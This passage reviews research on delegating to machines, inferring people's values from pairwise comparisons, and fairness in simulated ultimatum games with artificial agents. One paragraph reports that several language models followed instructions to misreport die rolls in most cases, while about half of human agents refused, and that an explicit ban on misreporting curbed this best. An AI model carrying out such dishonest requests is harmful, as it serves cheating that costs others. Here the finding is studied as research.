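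Vagueness explains two of the results less well. Rules leave nothing vague, so honesty should have stayed near 95%, but it fell to 75%, which Köbis and colleagues had not predicted. Plain language lets people be as vague as they like, yet it produced about as much dishonesty as the rules did. Perhaps people cheat more with the data sets and the dial because these present cheating as an option, whereas people writing their own instruction have to think of it themselves. A menu that included the explicit option "always report 6" would help to separate this explanation from vagueness.

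The number of options also affects the percentages. Only one of the dial's seven settings counts as honest, so people who set it at random would be honest 14% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. People who chose at random among the three data sets would be honest 33% of the time (original calculations). An honesty rate of 15% therefore does not mean that the other 85% of participants had decided to lie. The number of options can't be the whole explanation, though, because the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues used the size of the reports instead of these categories.

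These results are also hard to explain by salience. Participants who wrote rules decided in advance, as the people programming cars did, but they became less honest. One difference is that selfish driving harms other people in the game, while a false die report harms no other participant. Köbis and colleagues also ran a tax experiment in which under-reporting income took money from the Red Cross. People intended machine agents to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents 85.0%. This experiment compared two kinds of delegate, not delegating with acting oneself, so it doesn't settle whether harm to others explains the difference. A more direct test would be to give people both a rule table and a dial for programming a car in a social dilemma.

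### What people meant and what others read

The plain-language instructions show the specification gap more directly. The people who wrote them classified 25% as requests to cheat, while independent readers classified 40% that way. At least 15% of the instructions therefore looked dishonest to readers even though their writers had called them honest. Some of these writers may not have meant what they wrote. Others may have meant it but not wanted to admit it, a bias that Köbis and colleagues acknowledge.

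Human and AI agents also responded differently to the instructions. When the writer had asked for full cheating on the die rolls, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98% of the time. About half of the human agents refused, even though they were paid to comply. The human agents had the larger behaviour gap, which kept some of their principals' dishonesty from having any effect. For the models, the most effective remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instruction. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked less well. None of these models is current, so newer models may comply at different rates.

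### Learning values from comparisons

A designer can show people pairs of behaviours and infer their preferences from their choices, instead of asking them to state a preference. Such choices reflect both what a value means to a person and how much they care about it, and Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. Someone who prefers a slow, careful car journey may give safety a high weight, or may think the fast journey is more dangerous than others do.

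Their method therefore asks two kinds of question about each pair: which behaviour better serves a particular value, such as safety, and which one the person prefers overall. The first kind teaches a neural network a separate reward $R_k$ for each value $k$, shared by everyone. The second kind gives the weights $w_{j,k}$ that group $j$ puts on those values, which add up to 1. The reward for that group is then

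$$R_j = \sum_k w_{j,k}R_k.$$

Suppose the fast journey scores 10 for reaching the destination and 2 for safety, and the careful one scores 6 and 5. A person who prefers the careful journey must give safety a weight above 57%. If that person rated the careful journey's safety at 9 instead of 5, a weight above 36% would be enough (original calculations). Without questions about these ratings, the method couldn't tell the two cases apart. The same form could represent inequity aversion, where the three "values" to weigh would be one's own reward, being behind others and being ahead of them.

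Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested an algorithm that sorts people into groups with similar weights and trains a policy for each group. They used 15 simulated firefighters and 28 simulated car users. The table shows how often the learned rewards agreed with comparisons left out of training.

| Test | Overall preferences | What each value means |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 96.8% | Professionalism 96.7%, saving lives at all costs 95.1% |
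| Car | 90.8% | Achievement 88.6%, safety 88.3%, comfort 74.8% |

High agreement does not guarantee good behaviour. An earlier version of the method, which learned only from a fixed set of comparisons, matched 91.5% of the firefighters' overall preferences, yet the policies trained on its rewards were useless because the agents ended up in situations where those rewards were wrong. The new version largely fixes this by continuing to collect comparisons of what the agents are currently doing. It also merges people with different weights, finding only four to six groups among car users who had 14 different sets of weights.

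These tests favour the method because the simulated people all agreed on what each value meant and combined values using the kind of weighted sum the method assumes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues expect nearly everyone to agree on what values mean in many real settings. Fairness may be an exception, since people disagreed about the fairest division in the three-goods problem that Hosseini and Khanna used.

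Asking people to compare behaviours may also reveal preferences they would not put in writing. Choosing the better of two behaviours is much like choosing a data set, which produced more dishonesty than writing rules did. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who chose between agents based on their past die reports preferred dishonest ones. A system that learned from such choices could learn users' preferences accurately and still give them an agent whose behaviour they would be unwilling to describe.

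### A model of people among fair machines

These methods treat people's values as fixed, but people may behave differently once they deal with the machines. Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023), in *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, explore this in a mathematical model with simulated players of the ultimatum game instead of human participants. Each player has a share it offers and a minimum share it accepts, both at most half. Players tend to copy others who earn more. Without machines, and without information about what others have accepted, both shares fall to zero.

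Cimpeanu and Stewart add a minority of artificial agents that the other players can't identify. These agents are more likely to accept generous offers, and try to offer each player exactly the minimum that player will accept, which rewards players for demanding more. The model has three equilibria. In one, the players become as fair as the artificial agents encourage them to be. In another, they remain selfish. In the third, they accept offers from the artificial agents but reject all offers from each other, which Cimpeanu and Stewart describe as fairness towards machines and selfishness towards people.

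Suppose one partner in ten is a machine, and machines accept an offer of 25% half the time, one of 30% almost always and one of 20% almost never. In the fair equilibrium, players offer and demand about 27%. In the third equilibrium, they offer about 29% but demand 50% (original calculations from the published formulas). Players in the third equilibrium make everyone the same offer because they don't know who is a machine, but only machines accept it, and only machines offer as much as the players demand. Nine in ten encounters therefore end with both sides getting nothing, which is a large outcome gap for a designer who wanted to spread fairness.

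The third equilibrium arises because a player whose offers and demands already fail with other people loses nothing by demanding more, and gains from the machines. Cimpeanu and Stewart show that this equilibrium disappears if the machines' acceptance level is 50% instead of 25%, because offers then rise to meet the demands. But the selfish equilibrium remains possible, and which equilibrium the players reach depends on where they start.

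People often know when they are dealing with a machine, and they usually cooperate less with it than with a person. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) reports that language-model agents overcame this reluctance by acting fairly, but not by acting selfishly or altruistically. A designer who makes an agent more generous to win people's cooperation may therefore get less of it than one who makes the agent fair.
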